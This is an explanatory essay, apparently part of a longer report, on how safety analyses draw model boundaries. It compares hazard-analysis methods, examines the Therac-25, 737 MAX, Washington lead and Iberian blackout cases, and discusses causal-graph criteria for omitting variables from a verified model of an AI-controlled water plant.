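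Car makers use separate standards for harm caused by a fault and harm that occurs without one. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers begin with an *item definition*. It describes the function they are developing, such as emergency braking, along with its interfaces and operating environment. They then look for hazards that a malfunction of the item could cause. This analysis excludes cases where a braking system works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella. It also excludes damage to property and the environment, because the standard defines harm as injury to people.

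ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function is inadequate, such as when a car fails to recognize a pedestrian carrying an umbrella, or because people misuse the function in foreseeable ways. ISO 26262 covers faults, and cybersecurity standards cover deliberate attacks. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. This approach assumes that the list of known scenarios is incomplete, though nobody can count the missing ones.

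An automated car also has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that snow is harmless, provided that the car can detect when it is leaving its domain and respond safely. This resembles fitting a single chlorine inlet, because in both cases the engineers restrict what can happen instead of predicting it. However, the domain is a list of variables that someone chose. Suppose it specifies weather and road type but doesn't mention smoke. Under a closed-world assumption, the car may then drive into smoke that nobody has analysed, while under an open-world one it could never drive.

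### Comparing the methods on the same system

Leveson and Thomas write that, in all the many comparisons made so far, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system, using a different method each time. On average, STPA produced 44 percent of the safety requirements the students reported, against 33 percent for FMEA and 23 percent for fault trees. STPA was also the slowest, at 116 minutes against 94 and 88 for the other two. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each method had only three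 group sessions. The percentages are shares of what the students reported, so the experiment can't show how many requirements all three methods missed, which matters more for deciding what is inside the system.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found less difference between the two methods when they were applied to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. STPA yielded 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no counterpart in the FMEA results, but eight of the FMEA hazards had none in the STPA results, which contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. STPA did give more detailed causes. One person carried out each analysis, though, so the differences may reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

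Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes a related objection to the published comparisons with HAZOP. She argues that the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly. She prefers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, in which experienced teams applied the two methods to a fertilizer plant. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut a gas supply valve when one unit tripped, an omission that contributed to a real hydrogen fire. Neither team knew about the fire. This study is better designed than the other two because the fire revealed a flaw independently of either method. But it covers only one plant, with one team for each method, and Leveson, who developed STPA, has an interest in the result.

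The results would still depend on the analysts even if STPA did best in every comparison. At the water plant, a chemist using FMEA might mention lead in passing, while a team of software engineers using STPA might never think of it.

### Whose losses count

STPA can include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the losses it considers depend on who counts as a stakeholder. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically consult designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. That project applied STPA to algorithms used by public bodies and brought in other participants. Because the full method is complex, the researchers asked these participants to concentrate on the second step, mapping the system, although losses are identified in the first.

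The planning theorist Werner Ulrich has long argued that drawing a boundary is partly a moral choice. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) present his method, *boundary critique*, in *Critical Systems Heuristics*. They argue that any description of a situation selects some facts and omits others, and that once people act on the description, the selection serves some of them better than others. Nobody can check the selection against the situation itself, because any account of the situation is another selection. They conclude that no expert can prove a boundary correct. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022), Ulrich calls the final decision "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity".

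The method consists of twelve questions, each asked about how things are and how they ought to be. They cover who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts and who speaks for people who are affected but not involved. At the plant, this last group might include tenants in old houses with lead pipes, who drink the water although the landlord may be the company's customer. An ordinary definition of risk can exclude such people without anyone noticing. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* allows analysts to restrict risk to a specific group, such as people living within 10 miles of a plant. The total then excludes a family 11 miles away, however great the danger to them.

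One of the twelve questions, about which conditions of success the decision maker controls and which it ought to control, also exposes a weakness in STPA's boundary rule. STPA analysts usually treat control as a fact about the designers. But the water company could perhaps replace the householders' lead pipes if it had the money and the legal right. Its owners and regulators partly decide where its control ends, and that decision also determines what the safety analysis treats as someone else's responsibility.

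Boundary critique is much more convincing about omitted harms than about omitted influences. A measurement can settle whether leaves lower the chlorine by more than 0.3, whoever takes part in the discussion, but it can't show whether the tenants' exposure to lead belongs in the specification. Even for harms, a fair process needs the facts. If the tenants help write the list of losses but nobody in the room knows that the water dissolves lead, they will probably leave out lead exposure too.

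## What happened when hazard analyses drew the boundary too narrowly?

Few accidents leave enough documents to show what engineers analysed beforehand and what they left out. Four accidents that left such records involved a radiation therapy machine, an airliner, a city's drinking water and the power grid of Spain and Portugal. Nobody had formally proved any of these systems safe, but in each case the people responsible relied on an analysis that left something out.

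### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had carried out a fault tree analysis in 1983. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that the analysts left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The tree included computer failures, but the analysts assumed that only faulty hardware or random electrical noise would cause them. They gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

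The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that stopped an unsafe beam. AECL didn't duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

At a clinic in Texas in 1986, a Therac-25 operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Part of the program missed the correction, and the machine fired far too strong a beam. The patient was due to receive 180 rads, and Leveson and Turner give estimates of 16,500 to 25,000. Even after the overdoses began, AECL's investigators kept to the boundary of the original analysis. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that they assumed the hardware was to blame and examined only the hardware.

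There was no official inquiry, and Leveson warns in *Medical Devices* that only partial information survives about how AECL developed the software. Her and Turner's main lesson was that software shouldn't be the only protection against an overdose. AECL later added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. They point out that this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit measures the overdose itself, so its designers didn't need to list every possible cause.

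AECL also used a method closer to overapproximation. In the failure modes analysis that *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes, the engineers counted any combination of software faults as a single event. If software had caused the initial failure, they did not count on it to limit the damage. This is a cautious way to treat a component nobody understands in detail, but calculating the total risk still requires an estimate of the event's probability.

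### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. One 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how test pilots in a simulator faced a stabilizer that moved as far as MCAS could drive it. Boeing assumed that trained pilots would recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a known procedure if it continued. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic"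 and carries weaker design requirements.

The simulator tests left out whatever had caused MCAS to activate. In both crashes the cause was a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, although the aircraft had two, which disagreed by about 20 degrees on the first flight and 59 on the second. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude, none of which Boeing's test pilots had experienced in the simulator.

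The crews therefore had to interpret several alarming signals while MCAS pushed the nose down. Five seconds after they corrected it, MCAS pushed again. On the Indonesian flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They cut power to the stabilizer motor, restored it, cut it again when the problem returned, and landed safely.

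The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It also criticised the regulator for guidance that allowed such assumptions without clear instructions about alerts. Indonesia's 2019 final report on the first crash listed reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor.

Boeing's analysis included pilots but assumed they would always respond correctly. A nondeterministic model would also have allowed for pilots who respond late or follow the wrong checklist. The original version of MCAS is very unlikely to have passed such an analysis.

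### Lead in Washington's drinking water

In November 2000 the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the capital's water, replaced free chlorine with chloramine, a milder disinfectant made from chlorine and ammonia. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products that may cause cancer, and the EPA had tightened its rules on them. The decision was about limiting these by-products and controlling microbes, and chloramine did both.

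A separate federal rule covered lead at the tap. Engineers had designed the city's corrosion control plan for water containing free chlorine. In many older houses, years of free chlorine had coated the inside of the lead service pipes with lead dioxide, which barely dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, and once it replaced the chlorine, the coating changed into forms of lead that dissolve more easily.

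The lead rule requires action if more than a tenth of sampled homes exceed 15 parts per billion. In the year to June 2001, a tenth of Washington's samples exceeded 8 parts per billion. That threshold rose to 75 a year later and was still 63 in late 2003. The water authority tested about 6,000 homes in 2003, and roughly two thirds were over 15. Most residents learned of this only in early 2004, from the *Washington Post*.

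Researchers disagreed about how much harm the lead had done. In 2004 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported on 201 people whose tap water had contained more than 300 parts per billion of lead. None had blood lead above the agency's level of concern, but by then many had switched to bottled or filtered water. In *Elevated Blood Lead in Young Children Due to Lead-Contaminated Drinking Water*, Edwards, Triantafyllidou and Best (2009) studied children who had been infants during the peak. Among those up to about 16 months old, elevated blood lead was more than four times as common in 2001–2003 as in 2000. Among children up to 30 months old, they found no strong citywide link with lead in the water, but cases rose 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2003 in the highest-risk neighbourhoods. These are correlations, but they appear in the age group and places where tap water should have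 the strongest effect. CDC researchers later also linked lead service pipes to raised blood lead in the city's children.

A 2007 study for the EPA attributed the release of lead to the change of disinfectant. In August 2004 the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which forms a new protective coating in the pipes, and lead levels then fell.

The Washington case counts against fixing the small plant's specification one harm at a time. A careful engineer might add a limit on by-products to the limit on chlorine. In Washington, a limit of that kind prompted the change that released the lead, and a verifier that checked only disinfectant and by-products would have approved the change.

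### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind, because generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, included voltage in its planning and set a minimum amount of conventional generation for each day to keep voltages steady. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations that morning all showed that the grid could survive the loss of any single element. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that its automatic defences worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this sort.

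Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, explains that those defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. It quotes the panel's judgement that the defences were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". So the report supports the claim that the cascade lay outside the defence plans, but not the broader claim that nobody had planned for high voltage.

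Two variables outside the boundary mattered most. One was the voltage inside wind and solar plants, which determines when protective relays disconnect the plants. Operators normally monitor the voltage on the transmission grid, which can be different. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) tested how much this matters, using a method that checks whether an event could trip these relays. On four simulated grids with only transmission-side measurements, the method had too little data to reach a conclusion for 98 percent of the plants. The other was rooftop solar, whose small units disconnected in large numbers where grid operators couldn't see them.

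The cascade involved *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded power lines absorb it, while lightly loaded ones can produce it. In the half hour before the blackout, operators noticed power swinging across the grid, so they reduced exports to France and reconnected ten lines. These measures stopped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

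From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less and the voltage rose further. A transformer near Granada then disconnected 355 megawatts of generation, although the transmission voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. Each disconnection reduced absorption further and pushed neighbouring plants closer to disconnecting. As frequency fell, the automatic defences cut off customers. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that this raised the voltage further, because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power. He adds that blocking these customer cut-offs would not have prevented the blackout.

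Even the rules for classifying incidents did not account for voltage changes as fast as those in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a section of the final report, which notes that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds. This did not count as a voltage violation because only periods longer than 30 seconds do. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing for journalists, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and recommends updating the defence plans to cover fast changes in voltage.

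### What lay outside, and who knew

| Case | Outside variable | Type | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Remaining software errors | Omitted influence | AECL knew they were possible and excluded them |
| 737 MAX | The false sensor reading and its alerts | Omitted influence | Boeing knew of such failures but didn't simulate them |
| 737 MAX | How pilots respond to MCAS under many alerts | Feedback path | Human factors researchers had warned about it |
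| Washington | Lead dissolving from pipes | Omitted harm | Regulators knew the danger of lead, but hardly anyone knew the mechanism |
| Iberia | Voltages and disconnections inside plants | Feedback path | Plant owners knew their settings, and the grid operator knew of earlier disconnections |

AECL's hazard analysis was too narrow even though the system boundary was wide enough to include the Therac-25's software, which was part of the machine AECL had designed. Where Washington belongs in the table depends on the specification. If the Aqueduct had assessed the new disinfectant against a limit on lead, the pipe coating would have been an ordinary omitted influence, and sampling taps in a test district would probably have revealed it.

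The Washington case also comes closest to one where the missing variable was unknown. In November 2001, a year after the switch to chloramine, EPA scientists at a conference were still describing lead dioxide's role as "hitherto unrecognized". But a 1999 EPA manual had warned water companies that changing treatment to meet one rule could cause problems under another. Someone who heeded that warning could have tested old pipes in chloramine without understanding the chemistry.

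In the other cases, the relevant knowledge existed, but people didn't use it or the people who needed it didn't have it. The NTSB cites 1996 research, published by the American aviation regulator itself, which found that secondary warnings can make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, charts the hours of high voltage in Spain and the number of power plants that high voltage had disconnected, drawing partly on a 2023 talk from the grid operator. Bialek writes in his slides on the blackout that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", though in his later paper he calls the interaction between the oscillations and the voltage unexpected. Two makers of solar equipment had records showing that rooftop units disconnected when the transmission voltage rose, but grid operators couldn't observe those units.

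### How much accidents can prove

Anyone who knows the outcome will too easily conclude that the engineers should have included the missing variables. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that different outcomes had occurred. People told an outcome judged it more likely than people told nothing did. The outcome also affected which facts in the text they judged relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence. Engineers drawing a model boundary have to judge which variables are relevant before any accident, while investigators make that judgment after the accident has shown which ones mattered.

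Albustami and Taha think the blackout's minute-by-minute course would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible. They tested their screening method on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, under conditions like those in Spain. It flagged the drop in output that set off the cascade, along with 45 of the 73 other events they tried. More detailed simulations found 33 dangerous events, all of which the method had flagged. The warnings were therefore useful, but an operator would have had to find the one that mattered among dozens. Albustami and Taha also designed the method after reading the final report, and it checks only events that somebody has put on a list.

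Accidents are also a selected sample. Suppose engineers analyse 10,000 systems and leave out something that looks important in 9,000 of them. If one system in a thousand has an accident, whether or not its analysis was narrow, investigators will study ten accidents and find a narrow boundary in nine. They may well blame the boundary even though it made no difference. To show that a narrow boundary makes accidents more likely, they would need to compare these systems with similar ones that had no accident.

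The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the Therac-25, but its independent circuits shut off the beam, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. Portugal, like Spain, had plenty of renewable generation, but Bialek notes that its larger wind and solar plants helped to control voltage, and it had no voltage problems until the failure of Spain's grid spread to its own. In both cases, the safer system had a protection that responded directly to the dangerous quantity, but neither case shows that the safer system's engineers had a more complete model.

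Accident records probably also understate omitted harms relative to omitted influences, because a plane crash or a blackout gets an inquiry, while a slow harm may never count as an accident. The lead in Washington's water was discovered because a separate rule required tap water sampling. Without that rule, doctors would have had to notice a rise in blood lead that was hard to see even in citywide figures for children under 30 months.

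Some of these failures occurred well inside the boundary. The Therac-25's program had coding errors, which Leveson and Turner regard as unusual among computer-related accidents. In Spain, several conventional plants provided less voltage support than the rules already required, and some renewable plants had relays set to disconnect them too early. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control. A larger model of the grid would have helped little if it still assumed that every plant followed the rules. Washington is the clearest example of a boundary problem, because the new disinfectant did everything the Aqueduct had chosen it to do.

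## Can causal criteria tell us which variables to leave out?

Researchers often use a *causal graph* to answer questions about causes, such as whether leaves or old pipes matter to a water plant. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, but the graph can represent feedback if each moment has its own nodes, so that Monday's chlorine level affects Tuesday's dose. A variable's *parents* are its direct causes, its *children* are its direct effects, and its *ancestors* are all its causes, direct or indirect. Each variable's value depends on its parents and some random noise.

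Observing a variable is different from setting it. Suppose the operators raise the dose whenever the river is dirty. Their records may then show low chlorine at high doses, because dirt uses chlorine up. But if someone sets a high dose on an ordinary day, the chlorine rises. Setting a variable is an *intervention*, which deletes the arrows into that variable from the graph and leaves the others in place. P(low chlorine | high dose) is the probability of low chlorine after observing a high dose, and P(low chlorine | do(high dose)) is the probability after setting one. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) points out that the observed probabilities alone don't determine the effect of an intervention. For example, if A and B always occur together, the records don't show whether setting A would change B.

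A safety proof for the plant is about interventions, because the AI system sets the doses, possibly by a rule that no operator has followed.

### Common causes

A set of variables is *causally sufficient* if it includes every common cause of any two of its members. Suppose storms dirty the river and cut the power to the pump, and a model includes the dirt and the pump failures but not the storms. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency will link two such variables directly. An engineer who trusted the link might filter the river to protect the pump, which would not prevent the power cuts. Other algorithms allow for hidden common causes and mark the direction of such a link as undetermined.

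Researchers assume causal sufficiency to infer causes from correlations among measured variables. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable because nobody can observe everything.

Causal sufficiency is too weak for a safety proof, even where it holds. A load of leaves that lowers the chlorine for one step affects only one modelled variable, and the lead in the water affects none, so a causally sufficient model can omit both. Evans proves that modellers can treat a hidden cause that affects only one modelled variable as part of that variable's noise. But the noise then has to include the leaves' effect of −0.6, and the plant's model allows noise only down to −0.3.

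### Markov blankets

The *Markov blanket* of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once the values of all these are known, no other variable in the graph gives further information about it. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

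The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for probabilistic reasoning, and the variables they include reflect that purpose. In a full graph of the plant, the children of the dose would include the chlorine level and the lead in the water, and the age of the pipes would be a co-parent. The blanket of the dose therefore includes lead, as a safety engineer would want, but it leaves out lead poisoning, because once we know how much lead is in the water, a case of lead poisoning gives no further information about the dose.

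A blanket also makes outside variables uninformative only when somebody knows the values of the variables in it. If an instrument at the inlet measured everything in the water that reacts with chlorine, engineers could predict the next chlorine level without knowing about the leaves or a factory spill. This would help, because nobody would need to list what might enter the river. But the leaves would still use up the chlorine, and the AI system would still need enough time and a large enough dose to respond.

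Some scientists use Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends and its environment begins. They support the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes living things as if they were constantly predicting their surroundings. If these blankets were real boundaries in nature, engineers could perhaps discover a model's boundary instead of choosing it.

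Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this confuses what they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical boundary. In one of their examples, a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer. The hammer and the patient's motor command can both activate the same spinal neurons, so the hammer is a co-parent of the command and belongs to its blanket. If blankets were physical boundaries, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's interface with the world. They also argue that a blanket's location depends on which variables the modeller includes.

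The article drew 35 commentaries. Ramstead (*The empire strikes back*, 2021) replied that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, 2022) preferred a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, 2022) wrote that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". Bruineberg and colleagues answered that the two kinds of blanket are not the same because Friston blankets need substantial extra assumptions.

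Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that essentially all physical systems have them, and that the chance of finding one approaches certainty as a system grows. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports difficulties in two standard models of systems that haven't settled into equilibrium, a category that includes a plant with water flowing through it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) gives a method for finding blankets in data, but cautions that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system in two.

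A safety engineer probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. If Markov blankets are everywhere, she still has to choose which one to use. And a real boundary can fail to keep harm out, as skin does when someone swallows poison.

### Exogeneity

Economists face a similar problem when they use records from an old policy to predict the effects of a new one. Engle, Hendry and Richard's *Exogeneity* (1983) distinguishes three senses in which an analyst may take a variable as given, or *exogenous*. The table applies them to an analyst who takes the dose as given and studies how the chlorine responds.

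| Form | Requirement | What the analyst can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The way operators choose doses carries no extra information about how chlorine responds | Estimate the response without modelling the operators |
| Strong | Weak exogeneity holds, and past chlorine levels don't influence later doses | Forecast the chlorine from a planned schedule of doses |
| Super | Weak exogeneity holds, and the response stays the same when the rule for choosing doses changes | Predict what happens under a new rule |

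Weak exogeneity concerns estimation, and strong exogeneity concerns forecasting. A safety proof needs super exogeneity, the only one of the three that implies stability under intervention. At a plant with iron pipes, the dose can be weakly exogenous in the old records but not super-exogenous, because the AI system's new doses alter the pipe walls and so change how the chlorine responds. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976. People adjust their expectations when a government changes its policy, so relationships that held under the old policy may break down.

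Super exogeneity always refers to a stated class of changes, because no process stays the same under every possible change (Hendry and Santos, 2010, *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*). The engineers therefore have to list the changes they expect, and they can leave a change off that list just as they can leave a variable out of the model.

Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objects that the 1983 definitions use only the language of probability, which can't express causal claims. Some textbooks call a variable exogenous if its own distribution shares no parameters with the distribution of the outcome given that variable. Pearl shows that for two yes-or-no variables, either every variable is exogenous by this definition or none is, depending on how the analyst writes the same probabilities. He proposes a causal definition instead, in which X is super-exogenous for Y if P(Y | do(X))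 = P(Y | X), meaning that Y has the same distribution whether X is set to a value or observed to have it.

Tests for super exogeneity check whether the response of Y changed when the way X arose changed in the past. They can miss large changes. Hendry and Santos simulated two linked variables for 100 periods and drastically changed every coefficient for the last quarter of the simulation, while keeping the long-run averages the same. A standard test detected the break less than 13 percent of the time. The test almost always detected a much smaller change that shifted the averages, even if it lasted only one period.

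A change can be dangerous even if it leaves the average the same. Suppose 80 percent of the chlorine now survives each step instead of half, but the pipe walls remove a constant 0.3 per step. With the usual dose of 0.5, the chlorine still averages 1.0, since 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. Under the old dynamics, repeated disturbances of −0.3 could never push the level from 1.0 to below 0.4. Now four in a row bring it down to 0.11, which is below the safe floor of 0.2.

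### A trial in districts with new pipes

Suppose that 20 percent of a city's homes have old pipes. A new treatment gives these homes a 30 percent chance of excess lead, and gives all other homes a 1 percent chance. The water company tries the treatment only in districts with new pipes and finds excess lead in 1 percent of homes. It then extends the treatment to the whole city, where the rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%.

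In a city of 100,000 homes, the company would expect 1,000 with excess lead and get 6,800.

Super exogeneity fails here. The chance of excess lead was 1 percent among the homes that received the treatment during the trial, but it is 6.8 percent if the company gives every home the treatment. In Pearl's notation, the first probability is P(lead | treated) and the second is P(lead | do(treated)).

Whether causal sufficiency also fails depends on what the model describes. If the company picked the trial districts because their pipes were new, pipe age influenced both which homes got the treatment and which had excess lead, so a model of the city during the trial would need to include it. After the extension, every home gets the treatment, so pipe age influences only the lead. A model containing just treatment and lead is then causally sufficient, and Evans's result allows the engineers to treat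 pipe age as noise. Their graph would be correct even though the number they attached to it would be wrong.

Markov blankets don't help the company either. Pipe age is a parent of lead in the true graph, so it belongs to lead's blanket. But an engineer who works out the blanket from a graph containing only treatment and lead will get a blanket containing only treatment.

The trial data couldn't have revealed the problem, however many homes the company tested, because the results would have been the same if old pipes were as safe as new ones. No statistical test can separate two hypotheses that predict the same data. But if the trial had included ten old-pipe homes, the chance of finding at least one with excess lead would have been 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent.

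Somebody would have to suspect that the age of the pipes matters to include those homes deliberately. But the company could take sections of pipe at random from across the city and run the treated water through them in a laboratory. About one in five would be old, even if nobody had thought about age. Random sampling protects against any unlisted variable that differs from home to home, but not against one that changes over time. Washington's lead results were still within the federal threshold in the year of the switch to chloramine, so a short trial could have missed the lead even with the right pipes.

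### Searching the data for hidden variables

Statisticians generally can't detect a hidden common cause by collecting more of the same data. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. If richer patients are more likely to take statins and also have healthier hearts for other reasons, an analysis that omits wealth will misjudge the drug's effect, and a larger sample won't reveal or correct the mistake. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) warns that a false causal reading can even gain statistical support.

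Several recent methods detect hidden common causes by adding assumptions. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, compare the coefficients from different regressions on the same data. They prove that, with unlimited data, the coefficients agree if and only if there is no hidden common cause. Earlier methods needed either linear relationships or data from several environments, but theirs needs neither. Still, a result like this can't hold for all possible data. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that several hidden-variable explanations can fit the same observations, so every method has to restrict the possibilities, for example by assuming a particular form of noise or a known order in time.

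Experiments are a safer source of evidence. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes comparing the average outcome in a randomised trial with the average predicted from observational data. A difference suggests a hidden common cause. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, enough data from both observation and intervention can show whether A causes B, B causes A, or a hidden variable causes both.

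Another approach is to ask whoever assigned a treatment what influenced the decision, and *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes a systematic way to do this. In the pipe example, if a manager at the water company chose the trial districts because their pipes were new, a single question might reveal the variable that no analysis of the trial data could find. Asking wouldn't help if the manager chose the districts because they were close to the office.

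All these methods look for hidden common causes. Even a perfect method would miss an omitted harm such as the lead, which leaves no trace in the modelled data.

### What a true graph would allow engineers to delete

If the true causal graph is already known, causal theory identifies variables that can be left out. Suppose the harm is illness among people who drink the water. The engineers can delete every variable except illness and its ancestors in the graph, and the model will still give exactly the same chance of illness.

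The proof is short. Suppose chlorine affects the taste of the water, and the taste leads to complaints, which have no further effects. To calculate the chance of illness from the full graph, an engineer adds up the probabilities of every combination of values, including every possible number of complaints. For any given taste, the probabilities of the different numbers of complaints add up to 1, so leaving complaints out doesn't change the result. Taste then has no children, so it can be left out for the same reason. Baker and Boult, in *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation* (1990), call such variables *barren*. They also prove that the arrows alone can't justify deleting more, although particular probabilities might.

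Baker and Boult's result was meant to speed up calculations, and it applies to one question at a time. If the company asks how likely illness is given that complaints have doubled, the complaints have to go back into the graph, because they are evidence about the chlorine. They also have to go back if the operators respond to them. If Monday's complaints lead an operator to cut Tuesday's dose, those complaints are an ancestor of illness on Wednesday.

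Illness still has far too many ancestors to model, but engineers can remove some of them by *latent projection*. Verma and Pearl first considered this method in 1990, according to *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025). If a storm washes leaves into the river and the leaves lower the chlorine, an engineer can remove the leaves from the model and draw an arrow straight from the storm to the chlorine. If she removes a common cause, she draws a special link between its effects to show that they share a hidden cause. Merging several variables into a coarser one is a different operation that needs its own conditions.

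Evans proves that latent projection works for interventions as well as observations. An engineer gets the same graph whether she removes variables and then intervenes on one that remains, or intervenes first and then removes them. So the small graph correctly represents the consequences of setting the dose, even though it leaves out most of the world. The guarantee doesn't cover interventions on what she removed. If the town clears the trees along the river, for example, the arrow from storms to chlorine will no longer be right. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) states the same limit for hidden intermediate causes, whose effects remain stable as long as nobody intervenes on them.

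Evans also found a weakness in the older form of the method, which links the effects of a hidden cause in pairs. Suppose a pump, a sensor and a backup pump share a power line, and all three work half the time and all three fail the other half. Three separate hidden causes, each affecting only two of the devices, can't produce this pattern, but the older graphs look the same whether there is one shared cause or three separate ones. If a verifier treated the links as separate causes, it would exclude the possibility that the devices always fail together, and its model would no longer be an overapproximation. Evans's graphs fix this with a single link that can join three or more variables.

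All of these results depend on having the true graph. They do reduce what engineers have to know, since engineers can delete complaints without knowing how common they are. But engineers still need to know that complaints don't lead to illness by any route, and that is a claim about every arrow missing from the graph. They can't confirm this from the small graph, because many larger graphs reduce to the same small one. A variable that nobody has thought of has no arrows, so the theorem applies to it just as it does to one that experts have studied and found harmless.

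Which variables the engineers can leave out also depends on which harms the graph includes. If the only harm is chlorine outside the safe band, lead is barren, and the theorem correctly allows them to delete it along with the age of the pipes. If the graph includes illness as a harm, both variables are its ancestors and have to stay.

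## When does a coarse causal model agree with a finer one?

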